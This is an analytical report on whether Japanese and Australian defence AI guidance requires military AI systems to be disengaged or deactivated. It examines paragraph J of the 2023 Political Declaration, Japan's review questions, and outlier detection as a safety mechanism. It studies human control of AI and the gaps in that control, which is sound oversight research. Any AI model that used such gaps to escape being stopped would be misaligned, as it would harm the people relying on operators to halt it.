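# Stopping military AI in Japanese and Australian defence AI guidance

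## What it means to require that a military AI system can be stopped

Japan and Australia have both published guidance on how their armed forces should develop and use artificial intelligence (AI). Each country's main document contains a borrowed sentence about disengaging or deactivating a system that misbehaves. Japan took its sentence from a US-led declaration of 2023, and Australia took its from the ethical principles of the US Department of Defense. Neither country included the sentence in the checklist it wrote for its own projects.

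Military AI includes software that steers a drone or picks out ships in a radar picture. It also includes programs for payroll and promotions, as two Pentagon advisers, Steene and Jenks (2023), point out in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Japan's Ministry of Defense explains in its *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development* of June 2025 (the R&D guideline) that such software needs special care because it learns its rules from data instead of following rules that people wrote, and it may behave in ways nobody expected.

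Operators can stop a military AI system in two ways. Disengaging a system means making it break off what it is doing while it stays switched on. For example, if a drone is diving on a truck and its operator sees a red cross on the roof, the operator can order it to break off. The drone then climbs away, still sending pictures. Deactivating a system means switching it off, or switching off the AI function inside it. For example, if a warship's recognition software keeps labelling fishing boats as missile craft, the crew can shut the software down and go back to identifying vessels by eye while the ship keeps sailing.

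Deactivating a system and disengaging it from an attack are not interchangeable. Deactivating everything on board a drone in flight would make it crash, possibly onto people. Disengaging it from one attack would leave the faulty software running, and it might then select another wrong target. An engineer told only to "provide a stop" would have to ask which kind was required.

Speed makes all this harder. Suppose a recognition program makes one decision a second, and its operator needs ten seconds to see that the decisions are wrong and reach the switch. Ten bad decisions have gone out by then, and in a weapon one may be enough. So a stop button is only as good as the means of noticing the fault, and sometimes engineers do not leave the stop to a person at all. Steene and Jenks give the example of space rockets, where AI-enabled monitoring and self-destruct systems react much faster than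 someone watching a screen and so leave a wider safety margin. (An automatic stop can misfire too. A ship whose air defence shuts itself down in the middle of a missile attack is no safer for having the function.)

### Four ways to deal with stopping

Defence guidance can make the ability to stop an AI system a design requirement or a review criterion, cover it only by implication, or leave it out. The sample sentences below are invented.

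A design requirement is a rule that the system itself must have a stop function, for example, "The system shall allow the operator to halt an attack at any moment before weapon release." A tester can check this by ordering a halt and seeing whether the attack stops.

A review criterion places the duty on a reviewer, who must ask a question before the project may go on, such as "Has the project team shown that the crew can switch off the AI function at sea?" If the reviewer must hold the project back when the answer is no, the criterion works almost like a design requirement. If the reviewer may note the gap and let the project continue, the criterion ensures only that somebody thought about the matter.

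A requirement may cover stopping only by implication, as in "The system shall operate safely and remain under appropriate human control." A lawyer could reasonably argue that this requires a stop function, because nobody controls a weapon they cannot stop. But a contractor could also try to meet the requirement with a warning light, a geographical limit or a second sensor, and build no stop function. Whoever applies broad words such as "safety" and "control" has to decide whether they include stopping.

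And some guidance has no bearing on stopping in any reading: "The ministry will use AI to analyse radar data more quickly."

How firmly a rule binds is separate from which of these four it is. A design requirement worded with "should" is advice about design, and may be weaker in practice than a review question that somebody must answer. A rule's position in the document also matters. A ministry that quotes another government's sentence in a background chapter is reporting that government's view, and has not yet asked its own engineers for anything. What it asks of them appears in the list of requirements and questions that a project team has to satisfy.

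Equipment may have a stop function even if the guidance does not mention one. Engineers may fit one because an older safety standard requires it or because it is sensible, and governments seldom publish the weapon specifications that would confirm this. The wording of the guidance can show whether a project could pass every published check without a stop function.

### The Political Declaration and its safeguard on failures

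The sentence that Japan borrowed comes from the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), a short list of measures that endorsing states believe their armed forces should adopt. The US State Department presented a first version on 16 February 2023, at a summit on military AI in The Hague. A legal note published that October, *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), traces the approach to the Pentagon's AI strategy of 2018. In 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles, the last of which is that AI should be "governable". The note also reports that many states and campaigners wanted a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, while the United States preferred non-binding good practice, which leaves armed forces more freedom. An official of the campaign Stop Killer Robots called the first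 version "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years".

Under paragraph J, the last of the ten measures in the November 2023 text, states should put appropriate safeguards in place against failures in military AI. The two examples given are the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences and the ability to respond to unintended behaviour by a deployed system, "for example by disengaging or deactivating" it.

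"Should" makes this a recommendation. At the end of the text, the endorsing states go further and promise that they "will" implement the measures and release appropriate information about how they do so. That promise is political. Steene, who worked on the Declaration, and Jenks state explicitly that it adds no obligation under international law, so a government that ignored paragraph J would risk little more than embarrassment. Because the states promised to release information, it is fair to look for paragraph J in a country's public guidance, though "appropriate" lets each government decide how much to reveal.

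"For example" weakens the sentence more than "should" does, because detecting and responding are only examples of safeguards, and disengaging and deactivating are only examples of responses. A state could confine a system to a small area of sea, have it slow down and call for help when its readings look odd, fit no stop function, and still claim to have followed paragraph J.

The first version of the declaration was stricter. In the text that the trade magazine Inside Unmanned Systems printed in *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, states "should design and engineer" military AI with the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour. This was a design requirement, though a non-binding one, and a second sentence added "other appropriate safeguards". By November, the declaration called for appropriate safeguards and gave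 stopping a system only as an example.

Steene and Jenks do not explain the change, but their commentary suggests a possible reason. Paragraph J applies to every military use of AI, not only weapons, and they read "appropriate" as a sliding scale, with stringent safeguards where a failure would be serious and lighter ones where it would be minor. A compulsory off switch makes more sense for a missile than for a program that sorts invoices. This is a decent argument for a flexible rule across the whole field, but a poor one for having no firm rule about weapons, since the drafters could have kept the February wording for weapons alone. In a description of the Declaration that Steene and Jenks quote, high-consequence applications are still "capable of being deactivated", which is more than paragraph J requires.

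Both Japan and Australia endorse the Declaration. Thirty-two states had done so when the US vice-president announced the first group on 1 November 2023. Australia's ministers announced their country's endorsement on 3 November in *Australia joins declaration on safe and responsible artificial intelligence in the military* (Department of Defence, 2023). Ten days later, Japan's permanent representative to the United Nations, Ishikane (2023), said in *Statement by H.E. Mr. ISHIKANE Kimihiro, Permanent Representative of Japan* that Japan "fully endorses this Declaration". Neither government mentioned stopping in these statements. The Australian release refers to "appropriate safeguards", and Ishikane spoke of "exercising the necessary control" as autonomy advances, but these phrases at best imply that a system can be stopped.

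By December 2024, 58 states had endorsed the Declaration, according to Japan's Ministry of Defense. The United States sponsored the Declaration, and the endorsing states held a plenary meeting and set up working groups. *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* (Just Security, February 2026) reports that this process stopped when the US administration changed in 2025. In October 2025 the United States also voted against a UN resolution on military AI that it had earlier supported. At the February 2026 summit in Spain, about a third of the attending countries agreed on a new declaration on military AI, but the United States and China did not join, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026).

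Japan and Australia still cite the 2023 Declaration. Japan's defence ministry printed all ten measures in its R&D guideline months after the US administration changed. Australia's defence department states in its newest policy that the document implements the country's commitments under the Declaration. Paragraph J therefore remains a current commitment for both governments, although the meetings at which endorsing states could have compared how they keep it have ended.

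### The five documents

Japan's guidance consists of two documents. The first is the Ministry of Defense's basic policy, *防衛省ＡＩ活用推進基本方針* (2024), whose official English title is "MOD Artificial Intelligence Strategy". The minister announced it as the ministry's first such policy, according to the ministry's record, *Press Conference by Defense Minister Kihara on Tuesday, July 2, 2024* (2024). In it, the ministry set out where it wants to use AI and promised separate guidance for developing equipment. The second document, the R&D guideline, provided that guidance a year later.

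Australia has three documents. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (the Method; Devitt, Gan and colleagues, 2020) reports on a 2019 workshop in Canberra and adds tools for project teams, including a checklist. According to its cover, the report is not an official position of Defence, and on its release Australia's Department of Defence (2021) presented it as support for the "potential development" of policy. *Case Study* (Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan, 2022) then applied the Method to a command system that did not yet exist. The department published the official policy, *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2025), in 2026, although its copyright line is dated 2025.

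| Document | Date | Issuing body | Legal status | Stage of a system's life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic policy (Japan) | July 2024 | Ministry of Defense | Ministry policy, not a statute | No single stage; the ministry's use of AI in general |
| R&D guideline (Japan) | June 2025 | Ministry of Defense | Ministry guideline with which project teams "should comply" | From concept to the end of research and development |
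| The Method (Australia) | Released February 2021 | Defence Science and Technology Group | Workshop report, not an official position | Development and operation |
| Case study (Australia) | July 2021 in the publisher's catalogue, 2022 on the title page | Defence Science and Technology Group | Technical report, not policy | Concept; the system was imaginary |
| Policy settings (Australia) | 2026 | Department of Defence | Department policy, with "must" for its personnel; not a statute | From research to decommissioning |

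The last column matters for stopping because engineers have to build in a stop function long before a system enters service, while they can still change the sensors, the radio link and the software at reasonable cost. Japan's R&D guideline covers exactly those years, and the ministry can revise it without going to parliament. It is the most natural place in the Japanese guidance for a design requirement on stopping. Australia's policy settings cover the same years and everything after them, and unlike the Method, they bind the department's staff.

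## Japan's 2024 basic policy on AI

The basic policy that Japan's Ministry of Defense published in July 2024 does not contain the Japanese words for "stop" (停止) or "cancel" (中止). The passages closest to the subject of stopping AI concern human involvement, controllability and readiness for failures, and the ministry took most of them from guidelines for civilian business.

### Why the ministry wrote the policy

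The ministry gives two main reasons for turning to AI. Japan's population is shrinking and ageing, so the Self-Defense Forces (SDF), Japan's military, must do more with fewer people. Warfare is also changing, and the ministry cites American work on AI in command systems and Chinese work on AI-enabled uncrewed vehicles. Hinata-Yamaguchi (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Defence Planning*, adds that young people's low interest in joining also contributes to the staffing problem.

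The policy's timing was partly political. Tomida Haruka, a ministry official writing in a personal capacity in RSIS's *Artificial Intelligence for the Defence of Japan* (2025), notes that the United States, Britain and France had published their policies years earlier. Members of Japan's parliament had also been debating the AI-enabled weapons in Ukraine and Gaza, and Tomida expected a policy that openly acknowledged the risks to calm unnecessary worries.

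The ministry wanted the policy to connect scattered projects inside the SDF, win public understanding, and let companies and foreign defence ministries know what to expect. An engineering rule would be out of place in a document with that many audiences, so the lack of one proves little.

In its one-page summary, Japan's Ministry of Defense labels the policy's three parts Ends, Ways and Means. Part one gives the background. Part two covers what AI can do, where the ministry wants to use it and what the risks are, and part three deals with data, staff, research and international cooperation. By "AI" the ministry means machine learning. It considers a task suitable if people have identified the problem, a correct answer exists, AI can help to find it and there is enough data to learn from. (Picking out a ship on radar meets these conditions fairly well. Guessing what a foreign government intends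 does not.)

The ministry names seven priority areas:

- Target detection and identification: sorting radar tracks and satellite and aerial images faster than people can.
- Information gathering and analysis: collecting and assessing online material, radio signals and pictures.
- Command and control: drafting courses of action for commanders and improving targeting.
- Logistics: forecasting repairs and demand for supplies, and planning transport.
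- Uncrewed systems: steering them and deciding what they do next.
- Cyber security: spotting suspicious behaviour on networks and protecting AI itself from attack.
- Office work: taking over routine administration.

The ministry also encourages staff to try AI on problems outside this list. Hinata-Yamaguchi judges progress since then to be "modest and incremental", with more work on institutions and procedures than on equipment in use.

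### The passages on control and failure

| Japanese term | Occurrences in the basic policy | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 停止 (stop) | None | |
| 中止 (cancel) | None | |
| 制御 (control) | Four | Steering uncrewed systems; "controllability" in a quotation from the civilian guidelines; robots going out of control, in another quotation; the ministry's own aim of controllable AI |
| 人間の関与 (human involvement) | Two, plus one close variant | The need for human involvement when using AI; Japan's stated lack of intent to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons beyond human involvement |

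Two of the quoted passages, both under the heading of safety, come closest to describing a stop function. Under the first, organisations should make sure that people can control an AI system, with monitoring and a response "as necessary" for its nature and use. Under the second, they should plan how to deal with an event that makes the system unsafe and be ready to act promptly. Neither passage specifies the response, so both cover stopping only by implication. Acting promptly would almost certainly mean halting an uncrewed boat heading into a harbour, but it might only mean sending an email if the system were a translation program.

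In a third quotation, the policy asks developers to consider ways of minimising risks such as linked robots going out of control. It gives the example of guardrail technology, which keeps an AI system's output or behaviour within limits. A guardrail may prevent an event that would have required stopping the system, but it does not determine what the operator does when the guardrail fails.

The ministry itself commits to pursuing research and development of AI that is reliable, robust and controllable by humans. This commitment carries more weight than the quotations, though a contractor could still argue about what "controllable" includes. The ministry also mentions Japan's endorsement of the Political Declaration, but of the declaration's ten measures it cites only the duty to ensure, through monitoring and similar processes, that important safety functions have not degraded. That measure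 should keep a weapon's existing stop function in working order, but it does not require a weapon to have one. The ministry does not mention paragraph J, which gives the example of disengaging or deactivating a system. It left the details to the R&D guideline.

The ministry acknowledges that AI can fail through ordinary errors, bias from skewed training data, misuse, and "domain shift", a loss of accuracy when the data in use differ from the training data. It also warns that AI has limits in unprecedented situations, which are common in war. The remedies it discusses at length are better data, trained staff, and a cycle of collecting new data, retraining the model and redeploying it. Retraining could keep a recognition program from repeating a mistake, but it doesn't help a crew while the mistake is happening.

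### Support for human judgment

The ministry answers many of these worries by saying that AI only supports human judgment, so people must stay involved when using it. It cites the Japanese government's 2019 principles for a human-centred AI society, which describe AI as an advanced tool that assists people. A footnote on training says that even staff who only use AI should know that it can produce false information and that a person must make the final decision.

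If AI only ever advised, this would go a long way towards settling the matter. A commander who distrusts a draft plan can throw it away, and an analyst can ignore a label on a satellite picture. Nobody needs a special function to stop advice. (People do defer to machines more than they should, and one of the civilian passages that the ministry quotes asks for measures against this "automation bias".)

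The fifth priority area does not fit the description because the ministry wants AI to steer uncrewed systems and decide on their actions, to improve their ability to operate autonomously. The software's output then turns a rudder or changes a course without a person having to act on it first. A person may have chosen the mission, but somebody still needs a way to interrupt it.

Tomida describes the ministry's approach as "human-in-the-loop", which usually means that a person must approve an action before the machine carries it out. Under a looser arrangement, "human on the loop", the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can halt it. A human-in-the-loop system, although it sounds stricter, may therefore not let anyone stop an action once it has been approved.

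Suppose an officer approves a route that software has proposed for an uncrewed patrol boat, and twenty minutes later the software mistakes a ferry for the vessel it should be following. A person took part, as the policy calls for, but anyone who wants to call the boat off now needs a working radio link and a command for breaking off that engineers built in beforehand. A boat can also stop without human involvement, for example by cutting its own engine when it leaves a marked area.

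Japan's statement on fully autonomous weapons has the same limit. It covers only lethal weapons that operate without human involvement, which arguably excludes a weapon that a person launches at a chosen target, even if nobody can recall it after launch.

### How far the civilian guidelines reach

The passages the ministry quotes come from the *AI Guidelines for Business*, which Japan's communications and economy ministries first issued in April 2024. They published the current version, 1.2, on 31 March 2026, according to Kitahama Partners' *Newsletter (AI, Blockchain, IoT)* (2026). The guidelines are voluntary. The AI Act that now backs them contains no penalties, as One Asia Lawyers' *日本の AI 法制* (2026) explains, and only one of its 28 articles is in substance addressed to companies.

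Version 1.2 was a chance to write more plainly about stopping. In a briefing on the update, *AI事業者ガイドラインの令和７年度更新内容* (2026), 総務省 and 経済産業省 gave the spread of AI agents and "physical AI" as reasons for revising the text. Agents carry out a series of tasks on their own, and physical AI acts on the world through robots and other machines. The economy ministry's minutes of a February meeting on the draft, *第八回 ＡＩ事業者ガイドライン検討会 議事要旨* (2026), include a member's proposal to run agents in isolated environments with minimal permissions, to limit the damage when they behave unexpectedly. Another comment at that meeting was that physical AI needs a higher standard of fail-safe design than before. The minutes of the March meeting, *第九回 ＡＩ事業者ガイドライン検討会 議事要旨* (2026), include a suggestion to add fail-safe design to the guidelines.

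These were members' proposals and do not establish a duty in the final text. A fail-safe design leaves a machine in a safe condition after a fault, which may mean standing still for a robot arm or flying home for a drone. Such a design does not have to include a stop command.

Version 1.2 of the guidelines carries less weight for the armed forces than for companies. The defence ministry treats the guidelines as "one reference" and states that applying all of them to defence would be inappropriate. In support, it cites their statement that public bodies may need a different approach from private firms. The ministry's 2024 policy reproduces passages from that year's text, so later revisions do not automatically change it. The ministry can still follow those revisions, and its cyber division attended a March 2026 meeting on them as an observer, according to 総務省's *AIネットワーク社会推進会議(第32回) AIガバナンス検討会(第30回)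 合同会議 議事概要* (2026).

However, the ministry chose these passages because it considered them important for defence, so it cannot easily dismiss controllability as a civilian concern. A reviewer could quote the passage to a project team and ask how an operator would regain control of the system. The team would need to give a serious answer, but this reference alone would not require it to provide a stop function.

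The guidelines' sentence on human judgment offers even weaker support for stopping military AI. Under it, users should consider letting human judgment intervene instead of leaving AI to decide alone. The ministry cites this advice in support of human involvement in general. In the longer excerpts later in the policy, the same advice appears under fairness, where its purpose is to prevent unfair results. That is a good reason to have someone check a biased decision, but it has little to do with stopping a machine that is already running.

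### The new AI vision of November 2026

On 27 November 2026 the ministry published a successor, the "Defense AI Vision". It keeps the 2024 policy's ideas about human involvement, but it aims to change how the SDF fights, whereas the 2024 policy dealt with separate uses of AI. In *防衛省はなぜAI活用を急ぐのか*, a column in the technology magazine ASCII, 小島 (2026) calls the 2024 policy somewhat restrained by comparison.

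The first of the Vision's five principles gives judgment and responsibility to people. The Straits Times' *Japan Defence Ministry’s new AI vision vows more use, stresses human role* (2026) quotes the ministry as saying that "humans bear ultimate command and responsibility". The reported details are more useful for stopping AI. *防衛省がAI活用の新指針、5原則の1番目は「判断と責任は人間」* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that people are to set an AI system's purpose and the limits of its authority, supervise it while it runs, and have a mechanism for intervening when necessary.

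This goes further than anything in the 2024 policy, because a system either has a mechanism for intervening or lacks one. But it does not require systems to be designed with a stop function. An operator who can correct a boat's course can intervene, but may still be unable to halt its attack. The ministry has also not decided which missions need such supervision, or at what stage. 日本時事新聞 points out that those details depend on implementation plans still to come. For AI-equipped weapons, the Vision refers back to the existing rules.

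The word 停止 (stop) does appear in the Vision, in a clause about suppliers. The ministry wants to avoid depending on one company so that it can update, improve, stop or replace a product as needs change. This would usefully let officials drop a supplier's model that had become unreliable, but it is a procurement decision and would not immediately help a sailor whose drone was malfunctioning. Two other provisions could help with deactivation. The ministry calls for returning to an earlier version of a system where necessary. It also calls for considering other ways to carry on a mission when AI is unavailable, which would mean a crew had less to lose by switching the AI off.

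### The revised security documents

Both AI policies sit below Japan's three main security documents, all dating from December 2022: the National Security Strategy, the National Defense Strategy and the Defense Buildup Program. The government plans to revise the three documents by the end of 2026, drawing partly on the defence ministry's analysis of the US-Israeli war with Iran.

The ministry presented that analysis on 4 September. It concluded that the SDF must expand its use of AI to keep up with the speed of American decision-making, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Defense Ministry Stresses Importance of AI Use*. US forces had used AI to choose targets and means of attack, while Iran countered with large numbers of drones. Jiji's report mentions neither human involvement nor stopping AI. The conclusion is still relevant to both, because speed makes a wrong decision harder to stop.

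Japan would buy about 52,000 uncrewed systems between fiscal 2027 and 2031 under a draft of the new Buildup Program, according to *“温水煮青蛙” 日本渐进式布局军用AI暗藏多重风险* (2026), a report by China's state broadcaster, 央视新闻, citing unnamed people in Japan. The purchases would include some 10,000 long-range drones for attacking ground targets, 1,300 anti-ship drones and more than 30 uncrewed surface vessels for rescue work and missile launches. The broadcaster is hostile to the whole plan, and the figures may change before the Japanese government approves it.

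As of 5 December the government had not adopted the revised documents. It outlined them to the ruling party on 11 November and was aiming for a decision in mid-December, according to the Communist Party's newspaper in *安保３文書 概要判明* (2026). The outline of the National Security Strategy lists AI among six changes in Japan's security environment, according to Phoenix Television's *日本计划修改《国家安全保障战略》 框架方案曝光六大变化* (2026). That report contains nothing about a means of stopping AI systems. If the government keeps to its timetable, it may commit to buying tens of thousands of uncrewed systems before the defence ministry has decided where in their operation a person must be able to intervene.

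## Japan's 2025 guideline for research and development of AI-enabled equipment

Japan's June 2025 R&D guideline requires the Ministry of Defense to cancel an AI weapon project that fails a legal review. It does not explicitly require weapons to have a stop function. The guideline mentions stopping an AI system only in the background chapter, where it reproduces the Political Declaration, and the ministry's own requirements at most imply the need for such a function.

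According to the Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani* (2025), the minister announced the guideline on 6 June to help manage risk in all the ministry's research and development programmes and to let companies know what to expect if they join one. Hinata-Yamaguchi thinks the guideline is also meant for academics and firms that have long hesitated to work with the armed forces, and for allies who have doubts about Japan's information security.

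*The Significance of Establishing Guidelines for Responsible AI Application* (2025), a set of summary slides from Japan's Ministry of Defense, illustrates the guideline with four projects: an uncrewed combat-support vessel, a long-endurance uncrewed submarine, a group of uncrewed ground vehicles and AI for uncrewed aircraft. All four involve vehicles that move without a crew, so someone may need to stop one quickly.

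### Sorting projects by risk

The ministry begins by sorting AI-equipped systems with a single test: does the AI's output affect a function with destructive power somewhere in the system to which the equipment belongs? If it does not, Japan's Ministry of Defense treats the equipment as low-risk. If it does, the project goes to a legal and policy review. Equipment that passes becomes a "high-risk AI-equipped system" and goes on to a technical review. ("High-risk" is therefore a label for weapons that the ministry has already found acceptable. The unacceptable ones never get that far.)

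A program that predicts when a destroyer's engines need servicing is low-risk, unlike one that picks targets for its missiles. It is harder to classify an unarmed scout drone that labels the ships it sees and sends the labels to a missile launcher on shore. If the drone and the launcher count as one system, the drone's software affects a weapon and needs a legal review. If they count as two, the drone may be low-risk, even though the launcher would still fire at a fishing boat if the drone mislabeled it.

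Newspapers described a narrower test than the guideline's own. *Japan Announces First 'AI Weapons Guidelines'*, an Asia Business Daily article summarising reports in the Asahi and Yomiuri newspapers, defines high-risk weapons as those that can identify a target and attack it immediately, and low-risk weapons as those in which human judgment plays a part in the attack. If AI recommends a target and an officer approves the shot, the weapon is low-risk in the newspapers' version. Under the guideline, the ministry would have to review it, because the AI's output has still affected a destructive function. The wider test is better where stopping is concerned, since an officer who approved an attack on bad advice may want to call it off.

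For low-risk equipment, the project office checks its own work against the same technical requirements that apply to weapons. It does this at ordinary progress meetings, and nobody outside the office has to review the answers. This is sensible for maintenance software but less reassuring for a heavy uncrewed supply truck, which can kill people by failing to brake even though it has no weapon. Such a truck is a realistic example, because the ministry wants the ground vehicles in its slides to carry supplies and patients as well as destroy enemy vehicles. The risk test measures how close the AI is to a weapon, so it can rate a vehicle as low-risk even though anything heavy that moves needs a stop function.

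### The legal and policy review

The legal and policy review takes place before a project starts, when the reviewers have only a concept to judge. The reviewers sit on a body that makes overall decisions about AI-equipped systems, and they must include legal experts and the offices responsible for legal matters. The office proposing the project answers their questions.

Five of the seven questions come under requirement A-1, compliance with international and domestic law. Reviewers ask whether the concept avoids unnecessary suffering, whether the weapon can attack military targets only, and whether there are measures against attacks that would harm civilians out of proportion to the military gain. They also ask whether the concept allows precautions to protect civilians, from the choice of a target until the attack. The fifth question covers all other applicable law.

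Under requirement A-2, reviewers ask whether the concept allows an appropriate level of human judgment within a responsible chain of command. They must also confirm that the project is not a lethal weapon that operates with no human involvement. Japan's Ministry of Defense describes A-2 as its current policy and may revise it as international discussions develop.

The question about precautions comes closest to addressing whether a weapon can be stopped. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. A lawyer among the reviewers could reasonably ask how a crew would do that with the proposed weapon. But the law allows some weapons that nobody can stop after launch, such as artillery shells. The project office could answer that its crews will take their precautions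 before launch, and the reviewers could accept this.

If the reviewers find a project ineligible, Japan's Ministry of Defense cancels it at that point because the equipment might have unacceptable consequences. This is the firmest rule in the guideline. It applies before anything has been built, but it is easy to mistake for a rule about stopping AI, especially in English, where "canceled" could apply to a project or to an attack. The Japanese text uses 取止め, which means calling off something planned. If the ministry rejects a drone that would hunt soldiers by itself, there will be no drone to halt. If it accepts a drone that a soldier sends against a chosen warship, engineers will build it, and the power to cancel projects will not help the soldier stop the drone if it turns towards a hospital ship years later.

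Cancellation does reduce the number of dangerous weapons that anyone will have to stop. The rule is also evidence that the ministry was willing to attach a fixed consequence to a requirement it considered important enough.

### The technical review

In the technical review, ministry staff with specialist knowledge of AI examine prototypes of the weapons that passed the legal review. They check whether a prototype has the functions it needs to keep meeting requirement A in service, and whether the project office has taken suitable measures to reduce risk. They consult outside experts "as necessary". The review recurs at milestones, for example before the project starts, before design approval, before testing and before operational use.

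These reviews would be a good time to ask about a stop function. Reviewers could look for a halt command in the design, have testers try it on a range, and find out what happens when an enemy jams the radio link. Whether they do so depends on how they interpret the ministry's 17 questions, which are grouped under seven headings.

| Requirement | What reviewers ask about | Bearing on stopping |
|---|---|---|
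| B-1: human responsibility | Operator involvement and control; the roles of operator and AI; the operator's responsibility | Possible, through "control" |
| B-2: operator's understanding | Learning to use the system; preventing over-reliance; a way for the operator to deal with faults | Possible, through dealing with faults |
| B-3: fairness | Standards for the data; acceptable levels of bias; a way to make corrections | None |
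| B-4: verifiability and transparency | Records of data, methods and algorithms; a person who is accountable | Helps people to explain a failure afterwards |
| B-5: reliability and validity | Varied tests; realistic data; effects on connected equipment; maintenance; security | Helps to test a stop function if there is one |
| B-6: safety | A "safety mechanism" against malfunctions, serious failures and accidents | The closest of the seven |
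| B-7: compliance with law | Measures against breaking laws and internal rules during operation | Indirect, through the law on attacks |

The ministry specifies what happens when a project fails the legal review, but not what happens when the answer to a technical question is no. Reviewers could presumably refuse to let a design go forward, or they might record the weakness and ask the team to work on it before the next milestone. Even if a question clearly covered stopping, it would therefore be unclear whether a design had to satisfy it to proceed.

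### The passage about stopping

None of the 24 questions in the two reviews mentions stopping a system. The Japanese word 停止 (stop) does not appear in the 2024 basic policy. It appears twice in the guideline, both times in paragraph J of the Political Declaration, whose ten measures the ministry reproduces in a table in the background chapter.

The Japanese version of the paragraph is more precise than the English. In English, "disengaging" a system could mean several things, including disconnecting it, as a pilot disengages an autopilot. Japan's Ministry of Defense uses 交戦を停止させる, which means making the system stop a combat engagement. For "deactivating" it uses 作動を停止させる, which means making the system stop operating. A Japanese engineer reading the table can see that these are separate functions and that a weapon might need both.

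The Japanese wording is also narrower than the English "disengaging". If an unarmed patrol boat were following the wrong ship, "disengaging" could include telling it to stop following that ship. The boat is not engaged in combat, so only the second Japanese phrase would apply to it, and switching the boat off would leave it drifting.

In its English introduction to the table, the ministry writes that endorsing states are "required to implement" the measures, although the Declaration is not binding. The Japanese verb, 求められている, is softer and closer to "are called on to". In both languages, the ministry is describing what endorsing states are expected to do under the Declaration. It addresses its own project teams two chapters later, in requirements A and B.

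Most of the Declaration's measures have a recognisable counterpart in the guideline. The measure on unintended bias resembles B-3, the one on auditable methods resembles B-4, and the one on testing throughout a system's life resembles B-5. Paragraph J's counterpart appears to be B-6. Both are about reducing the risk of failure, and the Japanese texts share the words for "failure" (失敗) and "risk" (リスク). But paragraph J also gives examples of what to do when a system misbehaves, including the two kinds of stop, and B-6 has no such examples.

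The drafters may have shortened paragraph J and expected reviewers to remember the examples. The ministry's statement that the guideline is meant to make its commitments concrete supports this reading. However, the drafters had the wording on stopping available and left it out of the part that project teams must satisfy. The ministry also states that it based the requirements on Japan's 2024 working paper on autonomous weapons, and does not mention the Declaration there. It does not explain the omission.

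A chart in the guideline compares requirements B-1 to B-7 with other countries' ethical principles for military AI, and Japan's Ministry of Defense cites it as evidence that the requirements follow international trends. The American principle that AI should be "governable" includes, in the Pentagon's full wording, the ability to disengage or deactivate a system. The comparison is weak evidence that Japan's requirements also include this ability, because two sets of principles can be consistent without having the same contents, and reviewers work from the questions, not the chart. The ministry's summary slides list the seven technical requirements by name only and do not mention stopping a system.

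### Whether the requirements imply a stop function

The broadest argument for an implied stop function rests on B-1, under which reviewers ask whether the design allows operator involvement and control with "appropriate timing and degree". If a drone that had circled over a town for hours began to track a school bus, appropriate control would mean that the operator could make it break off immediately. Hinata-Yamaguchi also finds that the guideline puts considerable emphasis on keeping humans "in" or "on" the loop, and a person on the loop can by definition halt the machine.

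However, the ministry does not define "appropriate", so a team developing a missile that flies for 40 seconds could argue that the appropriate time for control is before launch, when an officer chooses the target and checks the area. B-1 is also mainly about responsibility, as its title indicates. Its other two questions cover how roles are divided between the operator and the AI and what the operator is responsible for, which a team could answer in written documents without adding anything to the missile.

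B-2 deals with an operator who notices a fault while monitoring the system. In the English translation, reviewers ask whether there is a mechanism that enables this operator "to improve the AI system", which would be an odd task for a soldier during an attack. The Japanese sentence makes slightly more sense, because 改善 can also mean putting something right, and it is more natural to read the operator as correcting the fault than the whole system. An operator who has to correct a fault in a weapon would probably want to stop the weapon first.

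But in the appendix, Japan's Ministry of Defense favours a slower kind of correction. It writes that the question addresses faults that operators discover as they use AI in real conditions, and it recommends a program that detects drift, a change over time in the data that the AI receives. If a recognition program gets worse each winter because it learned from summer pictures, retraining it after the crew reports the problem would satisfy B-2 without any stop function.

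The strongest argument comes from B-6, which has reviewers ask whether the team has designed a safety mechanism (安全機構) that reduces malfunctions and serious failures or accidents. Emergency stops are among the most familiar safety mechanisms. Factories fit them to presses and conveyor belts for this purpose, and a reviewer with an engineering background might consider the question unanswered if a weapon had none. Stopping a system that has begun to malfunction can also prevent an accident.

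However, mechanisms other than an emergency stop would also satisfy the Japanese question, which is about reducing how often malfunctions and accidents occur (発生を低減). That wording fits prevention better than response. Since reviewers ask for "a safety mechanism", a team with a good geographical limit could fairly answer yes.

B-7 adds a little by having reviewers ask whether the team has considered measures to keep the equipment within the law during operation. That law includes the duty to suspend an attack on the wrong target. The team only has to have "considered" the measures, and the artillery shell example also applies here.

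How convincing this is depends on the weapon. It is hard to imagine good answers to B-1 and B-6 for an armed drone that spends hours above a town and that nobody can call off. For a short-range missile, a team could give good answers without any stop function. The requirements do not specify for either weapon whether engineers should provide a way to disengage it, deactivate it, or both. A project could pass every question in the guideline without a stop function, provided its reviewers were satisfied with other safeguards.

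### Why detecting a fault does not stop a system

The appendix lists examples of software from a US Department of Defense toolkit that teams can use to check requirement B. For B-6, Japan's Ministry of Defense recommends PyOD, a free collection of programs for finding outliers, which are data points that differ sharply from the rest. The appendix is reference material, so teams do not have to use PyOD. However, PyOD is the only tool the ministry names for designing a safety mechanism, which makes it the best available evidence of what the ministry had in mind.

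An outlier detector scores each new reading by how unusual it is. One simple method measures how far the reading lies from the most similar readings in earlier data. Engineers choose a threshold, and the program flags every reading that scores above it. If a recognition program learned from pictures of ships in clear weather, a picture taken in thick fog should get a high score. This is useful because the recognition program might label the blurred shape a missile craft with high confidence, even though it has no good basis for any label.

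The drone keeps diving after the detector raises its flag, so engineers have to connect the flag to something that can stop the attack, such as a rule that breaks it off automatically or a warning on the screen of an operator who has a switch. PyOD does not include that connection, the switch or the radio link that carries the order.

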